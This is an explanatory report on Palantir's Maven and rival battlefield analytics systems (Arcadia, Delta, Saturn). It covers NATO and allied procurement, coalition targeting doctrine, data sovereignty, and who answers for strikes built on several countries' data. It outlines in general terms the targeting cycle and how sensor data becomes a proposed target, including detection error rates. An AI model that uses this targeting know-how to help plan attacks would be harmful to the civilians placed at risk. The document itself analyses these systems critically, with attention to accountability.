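# Military Battlefield Analytics Systems and Accountability Among Coalition Partners

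## What battlefield analytics systems do and how coalitions fight

A battlefield analytics system is software that combines military data from many sources and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to support planning, intelligence and targeting. The data may come from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and written intelligence reports. Data fusion means merging these data into one estimate of what is where. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and the US military uses in every region of the world.

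US forces relied on Maven in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the software merged radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generated options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. A commander could see a target and order a strike on it in the same program.

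Maven is replacing older tools as it spreads. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief estimates it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, attributes the user count of more than 100,000 to another Pentagon official. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the alliance had bought its own version.

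### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army developed Maven, calls it "an AI-based decision-support system". Such a system provides information or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

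The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters most when the system is wrong. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how a mistake leads to harm in each. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision-support systems therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, weakens that protection.

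The same system can also fall into either category, depending on how it is used. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has two modes on the same hardware. In manual mode the operator decides whether to fire, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target by itself. Something similar could happen with analytics software, without any change of setting, if its users approve proposals too quickly to examine them.

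In either case, the legal duties remain with people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. They may use computer tools, but they remain accountable for deciding that an attack is lawful.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise targeting as a cycle. The version in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six phases. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance. Staff identify and research possible targets, then work out which weapons or other means could achieve the desired effect. The commander approves a ranked list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. Officers can take a fixed target, such as a bunker, through all six phases in order. For a moving target, NATO's commands can use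 a faster sequence inside the cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

Suppose the North Atlantic Council, on which all NATO governments sit, has approved enemy air defences as a category of target. A sensor picks up a radar signal near a village. An hour later, a satellite photographs a wood in the same area, and image-recognition software highlights a shape under the trees that resembles a truck-mounted air-defence launcher. An analyst looks at the signal and the image and judges the object worth pursuing. This is the find step, and it can lead to a target nomination, a formal proposal that commanders consider the object for attack.

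Specially certified staff fix the launcher by measuring its coordinates precisely enough to guide a weapon to it. When NATO issued the doctrine, it could not make this measurement itself and relied on member states. A drone then tracks the launcher. Its video helps staff maintain positive identification, which for NATO means reasonable certainty that the object at this location is a valid military objective. The video also shows when villagers come and go.

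In the target step, officers check the rules of engagement, estimate the likely harm to civilians, confirm that no friendly forces are in the way and choose an aircraft and a bomb. They also need a legal assessment, because an object's place on a target list does not by itself make it lawful to attack. The commander who holds target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack of this type, then gives or refuses final approval. If the commander approves, the pilot engages. Staff look for any advantage to exploit, and compare new images with old ones to assess whether the launcher still works and whether to strike again. Under NATO's doctrine, the assessment phase also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

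Software can play a part in nearly all of this. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco found that soldiers could use it to call up sensor data, run recognition algorithms on that data, send a strike request up the chain of command and store the damage assessment. The corps showed that it could match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. It did so with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

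Army leaders want to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike a target. At that pace, a cell of 20 sharing the work evenly would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Very few people would be able to explain afterwards why a particular object was on the target list.

### How a coalition divides the work

A coalition partner is a state that takes part in a joint military operation, through NATO or a group formed for one campaign. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), a member government transfers limited authority over particular units to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the alliance's top operational commander. The government sets conditions on what those units may do, where and for how long, and keeps what NATO calls full command, which includes discipline. SACEUR can delegate authority to lower commanders,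 but no more than the government transferred.

Three joint force commands lead operations under SACEUR, at Norfolk in the United States, Naples in Italy and Brunssum in the Netherlands. Three component commands direct forces at sea, on land and in the air. NATO (2026) announced in February that its members had agreed to redistribute the top posts over the coming years. Britain will take over Norfolk and Italy will take over Naples, while Germany and Poland will share Brunssum in rotation. The United States will lead all three component commands and keep the post of SACEUR. Once these changes take effect, an order for an air strike could pass from a European joint commander to an American air commander and then to a pilot from a third country.

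Governments also set national caveats, which limit how a coalition may use their forces or data. One state might let its aircraft film a target but not bomb it. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, the officer who can approve a strike for the alliance may not be the one who can approve a particular country's part in it, so a strike may need approval from both. Officers often call someone who can refuse on a country's behalf a red card holder.

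Coalition partners do not agree on every rule. The United States accepted NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine with ten reservations. One rejects the doctrine's presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The United States holds that customary international law contains no such presumption. It also defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does. American and European officers assessing the same building can therefore start from different rules.

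Coalition partners may not see the same information, because Maven can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or security clearance. Probasco credits this feature with helping NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, because US officers could share information with each ally at the right classification level. But the restriction also means that an ally may help with a strike without seeing all the evidence for it.

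### The origin of Project Maven

Project Maven began as an attempt to help analysts get through drone video faster, because they had more footage than they could watch. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set it up with a memo dated 26 April 2017 and tied it to the campaign against Islamic State, according to C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017) describes a plan to train algorithms to pick out 38 classes of object, so that one analyst could do the work of two or three. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In December 2017 the team sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm that recognised objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance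 drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir stepped in (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). Probasco counted at least 21 companies working on the project, including Palantir, which rose to joint lead contractor as it became the main supplier of the user interface and of the software that passes strike requests between desks. Other firms supplied recognition algorithms to run on the platform. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026, every combatant command had the system, and the Pentagon was making it a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding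 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

### Accountability, legal responsibility and compensation

People who ask who will answer for a strike may be asking about accountability, legal responsibility or compensation. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. A commander owes it to superiors, and a government owes it to its parliament. Legal responsibility depends on whether someone broke the law. An individual can be responsible for a war crime, and a state can be responsible for unlawful conduct that legally counts as its own. Compensation is money or other help for the people harmed. A government can provide it without admitting that it broke any law, and a commander can explain a strike fully and honestly even if nobody compensates the victims.

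In 2019, a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha killed two farm workers and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who was on his way home from work at an olive press. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at the time. According to Shabibi, a Maven algorithm detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

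The rejected claim relates to compensation, and the unreleased review relates to accountability. An outsider cannot tell from either whether the attack was lawful, which depends largely on what the commander knew, or could have found out, at the time. This case was simple because a single country's forces carried out the strike.

### When several countries contribute to one strike

In the example of the launcher in the wood, the drone could belong to one state, the analyst to a second and the aircraft to a third. Palantir might supply the platform, and another company the algorithm that highlighted the shape under the trees. A NATO commander might then approve the strike, only for the vehicle to turn out to be a farmer's water tanker.

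Everyone involved can now give a true but incomplete answer. The drone's owner supplied accurate video. The analyst reported a possible launcher, which seemed to fit the radar signal. The pilot hit the coordinates in the order. The companies sold software that makes suggestions to trained people, and the NATO commander relied on staff work that had passed every check.

NATO's doctrine rules out part of the pilot's answer. Approval higher up does not relieve commanders lower down of their own duties under international law, so the third state cannot rely on the order alone. But most of the evidence that would explain the mistake is in the first state's video archive, the second state's intelligence files, and software logs that the headquarters or a contractor may control. The caveats that let those allies share their data may also stop them from giving it to the third state's investigators.

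## How the software reaches NATO and its members

An investigator who wants the logs of software used in a strike first has to find out whose servers hold them, which depends on how each force got its software. NATO has its own copy of Maven, the US military runs others, and Poland signed a contract for one in November 2026. Each installed copy, or instance, has its own servers, data, users and settings, and the owner of one instance has no automatic right to see what happened in another.

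### NATO's purchase in March 2025

NCIA finalised the contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025 on behalf of Allied Command Operations (ACO), which runs NATO's military operations under SACEUR. The purchase took six months from the first outline of the requirement, and the agency considers it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

NATO saved time by not holding a competition. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to negotiate with Palantir alone. A representative of SHAPE, ACO's headquarters, said Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations".

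That is a fair argument for buying quickly. Allies who work beside US forces gain from using the same software, and a system with years of operational use is less likely to fail outright. But use by nine members does not show how the system compares with other products. A competition could have required rival companies to explain in writing how their systems record users' actions and how a customer can move its data elsewhere.

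NATO also bought Maven before testing it at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where members check each year whether their systems can exchange data. A NATO official told Rozouvan that Maven would appear at the 2025 exercise only as a demonstration and that, for technical reasons, NATO would not formally test it alongside other systems.

NATO did not disclose the price of Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. Poland's later contract is worth roughly $300 million over five years, or about $60 million a year, but it is a poor guide to NATO's price because the two customers have different numbers of users and headquarters. Without a figure, the parliaments that fund the alliance cannot judge whether NATO got a good deal.

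The purchase also came at an awkward time. Breaking Defense noted that it coincided with disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. The United States had paused its intelligence support for Ukraine and resumed it two weeks before NATO finalised the contract, so European governments had just seen how quickly Washington could withdraw help that a military relied on.

### From the contract to 10,000 users

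NATO's staff began training on the system in August 2025. By March 2026 it was running at SHAPE and the joint force command in Brunssum, and the command in Norfolk was due to receive it in April or May. In *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*, Rozouvan quotes Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Morley also urged care in how staff enter and extract data.

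The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA confirmed in a letter that the software met all of ACO's requirements, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said this gave full authorisation to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

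Both approvals are narrower than that quotation suggests. Security accreditation concerns the protection of classified information and does not test whether the software's target proposals are right. SHAPE said the "technical" milestone prepared the way for further use across ACO's subordinate headquarters, so the software was finished before all its intended users had started using it.

David has since said the system has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. That is about a tenth as many as the US military's version has. The figure does not separate people who work on targets from those who use the system for supplies, planning or briefings.

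The task force behind the system has eight people and plans to double in size. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports David's statement that more than 50 applications were added to the system during 2025. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that the task force reaches milestones in days or weeks, where older NATO programmes took years. An investigator would therefore need to know which version of the software was running on the day of a strike, because the version in use a month later could behave differently.

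All 32 members and everyone in ACO have access to the system, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation. David says the generals and admirals support it, and that the resistance comes from mid-ranking officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

### Using NATO's instance

The simplest route for a member state is to let its officers use NATO's instance. The state needs no contract of its own. Its officers see the same platform as their colleagues from other countries, and the state can restrict how NATO uses any intelligence it supplies.

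In exchange, the state gives up most choices about the software, because NATO controls the updates and decides which AI models to connect. SHAPE says the platform can support any model, gives models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as examples, and says more will follow. A government that distrusts one of these models can object within the alliance, but it cannot remove the model from the shared system by itself.

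This route also ties the software to NATO's own work. A state that joins a US-led coalition outside NATO, or runs an operation on its own, cannot assume that it may use the alliance's instance there, which is one reason to buy a separate one.

### Poland and Britain buy from Palantir

Poland signed its contract on 27 November 2026. According to *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026), the talks date back to 2023 and the Polish version is called Saturn.

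The Polish army had been trying to build such a system itself. Świerczyński (2026) argues in *Czar czy czort?* that the army could not have caught up within a few years with a product that Palantir has developed for more than a decade. Świerczyński describes the purchase as a five-year "subscription". The term starts when the Polish cyber forces put the system into operation, so installation delays would not use it up.

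The defence ministry has promised that the data will stay on Polish military infrastructure and that Palantir will have no access to the system and no way to shut it down remotely, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026). If so, Palantir will still write the updates, but Polish staff will have to install them and can refuse any they distrust.

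The public has to take much of this on trust. In early November, protesters marched to the presidential palace and demanded an independent, public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate before the signing. The ministry relied instead on checks by the intelligence services and the military. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) takes its account of those checks from *Polska Zbrojna*, a magazine whose publisher belongs to the defence ministry. According to the magazine, the general staff and the cyber command studied the product, and the state's legal office approved the contract. These checks help guard against a careless purchase, but they don't let outsiders confirm that the remote shutdown does not exist.

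Polish officials assessed, among other criteria, how well the software would work with NATO's operational and strategic commands, which already had Maven. NATO's purchase thus made it easier for Palantir to sell to a member, and each further sale makes compatibility a stronger argument for the next customer.

Britain is also working with Palantir while developing its own system. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership under which the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country, and the Ministry of Defence would look for projects worth up to £750 million over five years. The ministry then gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding. The ministry says it keeps control of its data.

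British officers are also discussing how their future command system will connect to Maven, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026). A French colonel who had spoken with them thought that the British concept was well established but that some of the technology was still missing.

### France builds Arcadia

France has gone furthest among NATO's members in building an alternative. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, calls the French system, Arcadia, "our response to Maven". The army has developed it with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and used it in exercises in Romania and France. The army has also made its own large language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff.

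Arcadia gives France a say in nearly every part of the system. French forces can decide where the data is stored, which models to use and when to install an update, and the main suppliers are subject to French or European law. France still depends on companies that can fail, raise prices or fall behind, but a French government has more influence over Thales than over Palantir.

Justel also questioned how well Maven works with other systems. NATO has a set of standards called Federated Mission Networking, which lets each country bring its own system to an operation and connect it to the others. Justel told Ruitenberg that Arcadia follows these standards and that Maven did not incorporate their requirements. Palantir replied that Maven complies with their "principles" and that it was working with NATO on official certification. A SHAPE spokesperson said that NATO's version of Maven allows systems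 to work together and that countries are free to choose their own systems.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, because France hopes to offer Arcadia to its neighbours. In June 2026 David's team was still seeking final certification, as Palantir acknowledges, although the team had already connected Maven to more than ten NATO systems.

The standards affect accountability because they determine whether a country can keep its own system and still share a battlefield picture with its allies. If they work well, French officers can stay on Arcadia, exchange data with colleagues on Maven and keep a French record of what they received. Otherwise, France must either join the American system or see less than its allies.

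Arcadia is not finished. A deputy head of the French procurement agency expects to sign some of the contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a usable version by mid-2027, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. According to Justel, other European officers say they chose Maven "because there's no choice" and would switch if Europe built an alternative.

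### Germany and the Netherlands look elsewhere

Germany intends to introduce a different system in 2027. In September 2026 its armed forces were reviewing offers from 30 companies, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). By mid-November they had a shortlist that did not include Palantir.

*Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters report, places the German search within a wider effort by European defence ministries to rely less on American technology. An unnamed source told Reuters that none of the products on the list matches Palantir's, but expected them to give Germany control of its own data and meet about 80% of its needs within a year. The figure is one person's estimate, and the importance of the shortfall depends on which needs go unmet. A missing link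 to allied targeting systems could keep German forces out of some operations, which would be more serious than lacking a logistics tool.

One possible supplier is Helsing, a German military AI company. On 11 November it presented Clarity, a platform for detecting targets and assigning them to weapons, as hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) reports. Helsing says it could deliver a first version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to fight first in a war with Russia.

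The Netherlands already uses some Palantir products, but plans to move to European software within two years. Its officials have begun meeting possible suppliers.

Neither country can avoid Maven entirely this way, because German and Dutch officers serve in NATO headquarters that run it. Germany is also due to share command of Brunssum with Poland. A German commander there could plan an operation on Maven while German units in the field use a different system. The record of any strike would then be split between NATO's instance of Maven and the German units' system.

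### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine is not a NATO member, but its Delta system is the clearest example of a country building such software while fighting. Volunteers began the work after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the defence ministry later took it over. Delta puts drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared map. Its developers work close to its users, so they can change the software in response to complaints from the front without negotiating with a foreign company.

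In February 2023, Ukraine's government formally adopted Delta and allowed the system's cloud components to be hosted abroad, where Russian missiles could not easily reach them. This choice was unusual; Warsaw and NATO insist on controlling their own servers. Ukraine accepted the risk that a foreign host, or the host's government, might one day cut the connection because it judged that keeping the servers at home was more dangerous.

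The table sets out who has control under each route.

| | NATO's instance | Poland's Saturn | France's Arcadia | Ukraine's Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | NATO, with limits set by the supplying state | Poland | France | Ukraine |
| **Servers** | NATO data centres | Polish military | France | Partly in foreign clouds |
| **Updates** | Palantir writes, NATO approves | Palantir writes, Polish staff must install | French army and its suppliers | Ukrainian defence ministry |
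| **AI models** | NATO | Unclear | French army | Ukrainian defence ministry |
| **Who could stop the service** | NATO; Palantir could end support | Poland; Palantir could decline to renew | France; suppliers could end support | Ukraine; foreign hosts could cut access |

### What "full sovereignty" covers

David denies that NATO depends on Palantir in any significant way. David told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre and controls all updates, and described this as "full sovereignty". Fiona Bradley, who works on deployments at Palantir, said that the alliance also owns the software and that NATO personnel operate it.

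These protections are substantial. If they work as described, Palantir cannot read NATO's intelligence, and a dispute with the company would not shut down the system at Brunssum. They also leave the audit logs with NATO, so an investigator would know who holds them.

Ownership of the software is harder to interpret. It could mean that NATO may use its copy indefinitely, or that NATO holds the source code and may hire another company to change it. Bradley did not specify which. The difference would matter little in the first week after a break with Palantir but a great deal after a year. By then NATO would want to fix security flaws, connect new drones and add newer AI models, which would require both the code and the skills to change it. The team measures its progress in days and weeks, so a version that could not be updated would be out of date quite soon.

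Critics in Poland worry about this longer period. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that the contract would deepen dependence on the United States and weaken the prospects of European products. Piotr Mieczkowski, who represents the technology industry, objected to relying on a supplier from outside Europe. Using Polish servers does not resolve either objection. After five years of training its officers and arranging its data around Maven, Poland will have to renew the subscription on terms that Palantir can influence, or pay to start again.

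Oren (2026), in *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*, reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Karp has a commercial interest, but some European officials accept part of his premise. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* cites government and military officials who say that Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience. A country that waits for one may have to fight with less capable software in the meantime.

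The people who control the software include the two US Army officers who lead Task Force Maven and SACEUR, who is also American. They serve NATO in those posts, and allied governments can challenge their decisions through the alliance. David says that NATO controls the updates, but no single member, such as Poland or Germany, does, so each may have little sovereignty of its own over the software.

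Three recent disputes show which kinds of interruption these arrangements could withstand.

### The US intelligence pause of March 2025

In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that supplies commercial satellite images. It lifted the pause about a week later, on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

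Ukraine lost a supply of information that it could not quickly replace, above all about targets deep behind the Russian lines. This did not require any interference with Delta, and Ukraine kept its software, its servers and its own data, including a great deal of drone video. Commercial images were not a safe substitute for the lost information, because the US government controlled the accounts through which Ukraine received them.

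NATO's claim to sovereignty does not cover its dependence on American satellite images and intercepted signals, which could stop arriving even if its servers ran perfectly. The alliance has relied on its members even to measure target coordinates precisely. A European product such as Arcadia would not help either, because it can display only what somebody collects. Germany or France would need more satellites and aircraft of their own, which cost far more than software and take longer to build.

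A partial interruption would raise harder questions of responsibility than a total one. If an ally stopped sharing images of a town but the software kept showing the older ones, an officer could approve a strike based on a picture that was a week out of date. The ally could say it was entitled to withhold its intelligence, and the officer could say the screen showed a valid target. Responsibility would then depend heavily on whether the software had marked the gap in the images.

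### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the Israeli defence ministry was using.

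NATO and Poland have planned for this kind of interruption. Microsoft could disable the services because they ran on its own computers. A supplier with no access to a customer's servers could not do the same, so the Polish ministry's promise, if accurate, is an improvement on an ordinary cloud contract in this respect.

The cut-off was also limited, since Microsoft stopped only particular services and kept its other work with the Israeli military. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. A well-prepared customer can withstand the loss of a supplier if it can move its data and another company will store it.

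But the case also shows a disadvantage of sovereignty. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company enforced them after journalists revealed what its customer was doing. The company said it had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. Palantir would have fewer such records about software running inside a closed Polish military network, and no way to disable it. A state that protects itself from a hostile or unreliable supplier in this way also prevents a supplier with a justified objection from intervening. Once the state has removed the company's access, its own inspectors, courts and parliament have to check how the software is used.

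### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The third dispute concerned an AI model that works inside other companies' products. Anthropic, an American AI company, had offered its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform since late 2024. Its contracts forbade "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to trace Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to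 remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Two courts have since reached different results on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security. Her order blocked the wider campaign, in which the government had told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors to stop even unrelated business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

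On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic. It upheld the department's separate decision to exclude Claude from its information systems under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The exclusion also covers contractors who build Claude into those systems. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

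In this case the Pentagon, as the customer, ended its own access to the model by rejecting the supplier's conditions, and the supplier lost a customer it wanted to keep. Even so, the department gave itself up to six months to remove the product, the same length of time NATO took to buy Maven. Replacing a model means finding every tool that uses it and checking that the substitute does the same job.

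NATO is in a better position to handle a dispute over terms than a customer with a single model, because its instance can use models from several companies. Mistral and Meta have released models that customers can download and run on their own machines, and neither company can remotely disable a downloaded copy. If NATO uses such copies, it would lose access to later versions and support in a dispute, but the existing model would keep working.

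A coalition still has reason to care how the American dispute ends. Anthropic's second condition protected only Americans from mass surveillance, so it did not cover Polish or German citizens whose data entered the same system. The Pentagon's preferred clause removes even limits of that kind and leaves only the law. Yet the allies do not all interpret the law the same way, as the American reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine show. A European government that wants a stricter limit on how AI handles its data, or on the strikes its forces support, cannot count on an American company to write it into a contract with the Pentagon. The government will have to impose the limit itself, as a condition on the forces and intelligence it provides to the coalition.

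## How data from many sources becomes a proposed target

When an ally sends drone video or a radar report to a shared system, software and staff process it in several steps before it leads to a target nomination. An error can enter at any step. The table shows these steps for the suspected launcher in the wood. In practice, some steps overlap, and analysts can go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
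|---|---|---|---|
| **Ingestion** | Radar signal, satellite photo, drone video | Records with a time, a place and a source | Wrong clock or coordinates; missing source |
| **Object detection** | Satellite photo | A box labelled "launcher", with a score | A water tanker gets the label |
| **Matching** | The radar signal and the box | One object with two pieces of evidence | The signal came from another vehicle |
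| **Shared data model** | The matched object | An entry that many users can see | "Possible launcher" becomes "launcher" |
| **Ranking** | All entries of the chosen types | An ordered list | A doubtful object ranks high because it would matter if real |
| **Language-model summary** | Reports that mention the object | A short text for the staff | An invented or missing detail |
| **Nomination** | The entry and the summary | A formal proposal | The evidence stays behind |
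| **Weapon pairing** | The nomination and the positions of friendly units | A list of possible aircraft and weapons | An option that an ally's government forbids |

### Ingestion

Ingestion means bringing data into the system and converting it to a common format. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed data from 179 sources into Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

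Many military sensors use their own data formats, and before Project Maven some analysts worked from printouts collected from different terminals. Drew Cukor, its first director, has said that staff then spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Small mistakes in the conversion can matter a great deal. A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a sensor whose clock is off by 30 seconds could place it in the wrong village. The record also needs to identify who supplied the data and which sensor it came from. If the conversion drops that information, staff may later count the same observation twice.

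### Object detection and base rates

A detection model learns from labelled examples. Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The trained model scans new images and marks anything that resembles its examples. Maven puts a yellow box around the object, and an analyst can check the label. Somebody also has to set the minimum score an object needs to appear on the screen. A lower minimum finds more of the objects being sought but produces more false alarms.

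In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. So a model screens the images first, and people mostly see what it flags. The share of flagged objects that are real targets depends heavily on how rare real targets are.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 truck-sized objects, of which 100 are launchers. The model detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. It therefore finds 90 launchers, misses ten, and flags 198 objects that are not launchers. Analysts receive 288 alerts, of which only about 31% are correct.

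The manufacturer could truthfully call this model 98% accurate because it classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but most of those are ordinary trucks that it correctly didn't flag. An analyst needs to know what share of its alerts are correct, which varies by location. In an area with only ten launchers among 10,000 objects, the same model would produce nine correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Analysts who learned to trust its alerts while watching an armoured column would trust them far too much over farmland.

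The main argument for data fusion is that a second sensor can remove most false alarms. Suppose a radar with the same error rates checks all 288 alerts. It confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and about four of the 198 false alarms, so 95% of the remaining alerts are right. However, the two sensors together miss 19 launchers instead of ten. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, told Defense One (2025) that to distinguish combatants from others, "you need to have layers".

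The calculation is valid only if the radar's errors are unrelated to the camera's. A second algorithm analyzing the same photograph may mistake the same water tanker for a launcher, for the same reason.

### Maven's published accuracy

The oldest figure comes from Maven's first combat trials, where the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine. Kraus (2026), citing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true if the first figure measures how often the algorithm labelled an object correctly and the second measures the share of its alerts that were false, which can be large even for a good detector.

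The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts became public in early 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. Maven's success rate was lower outside deserts, which dominated its training data. These figures are now out of date. The corps was then working in 90-day cycles of development and testing, as Probasco describes, and at that pace the developers have had time for about 11 more. The 60% figure also comes without a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many of the alerts were right.

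Manson's book shows how much a model's performance depends on the setting. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models started to find things after the Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv.

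Developers can fix this kind of failure, but they may need images from the new battlefield to do it. A coalition that moves Maven to a new region should expect more mistakes in the first weeks, when its commanders may also be under the most pressure to act.

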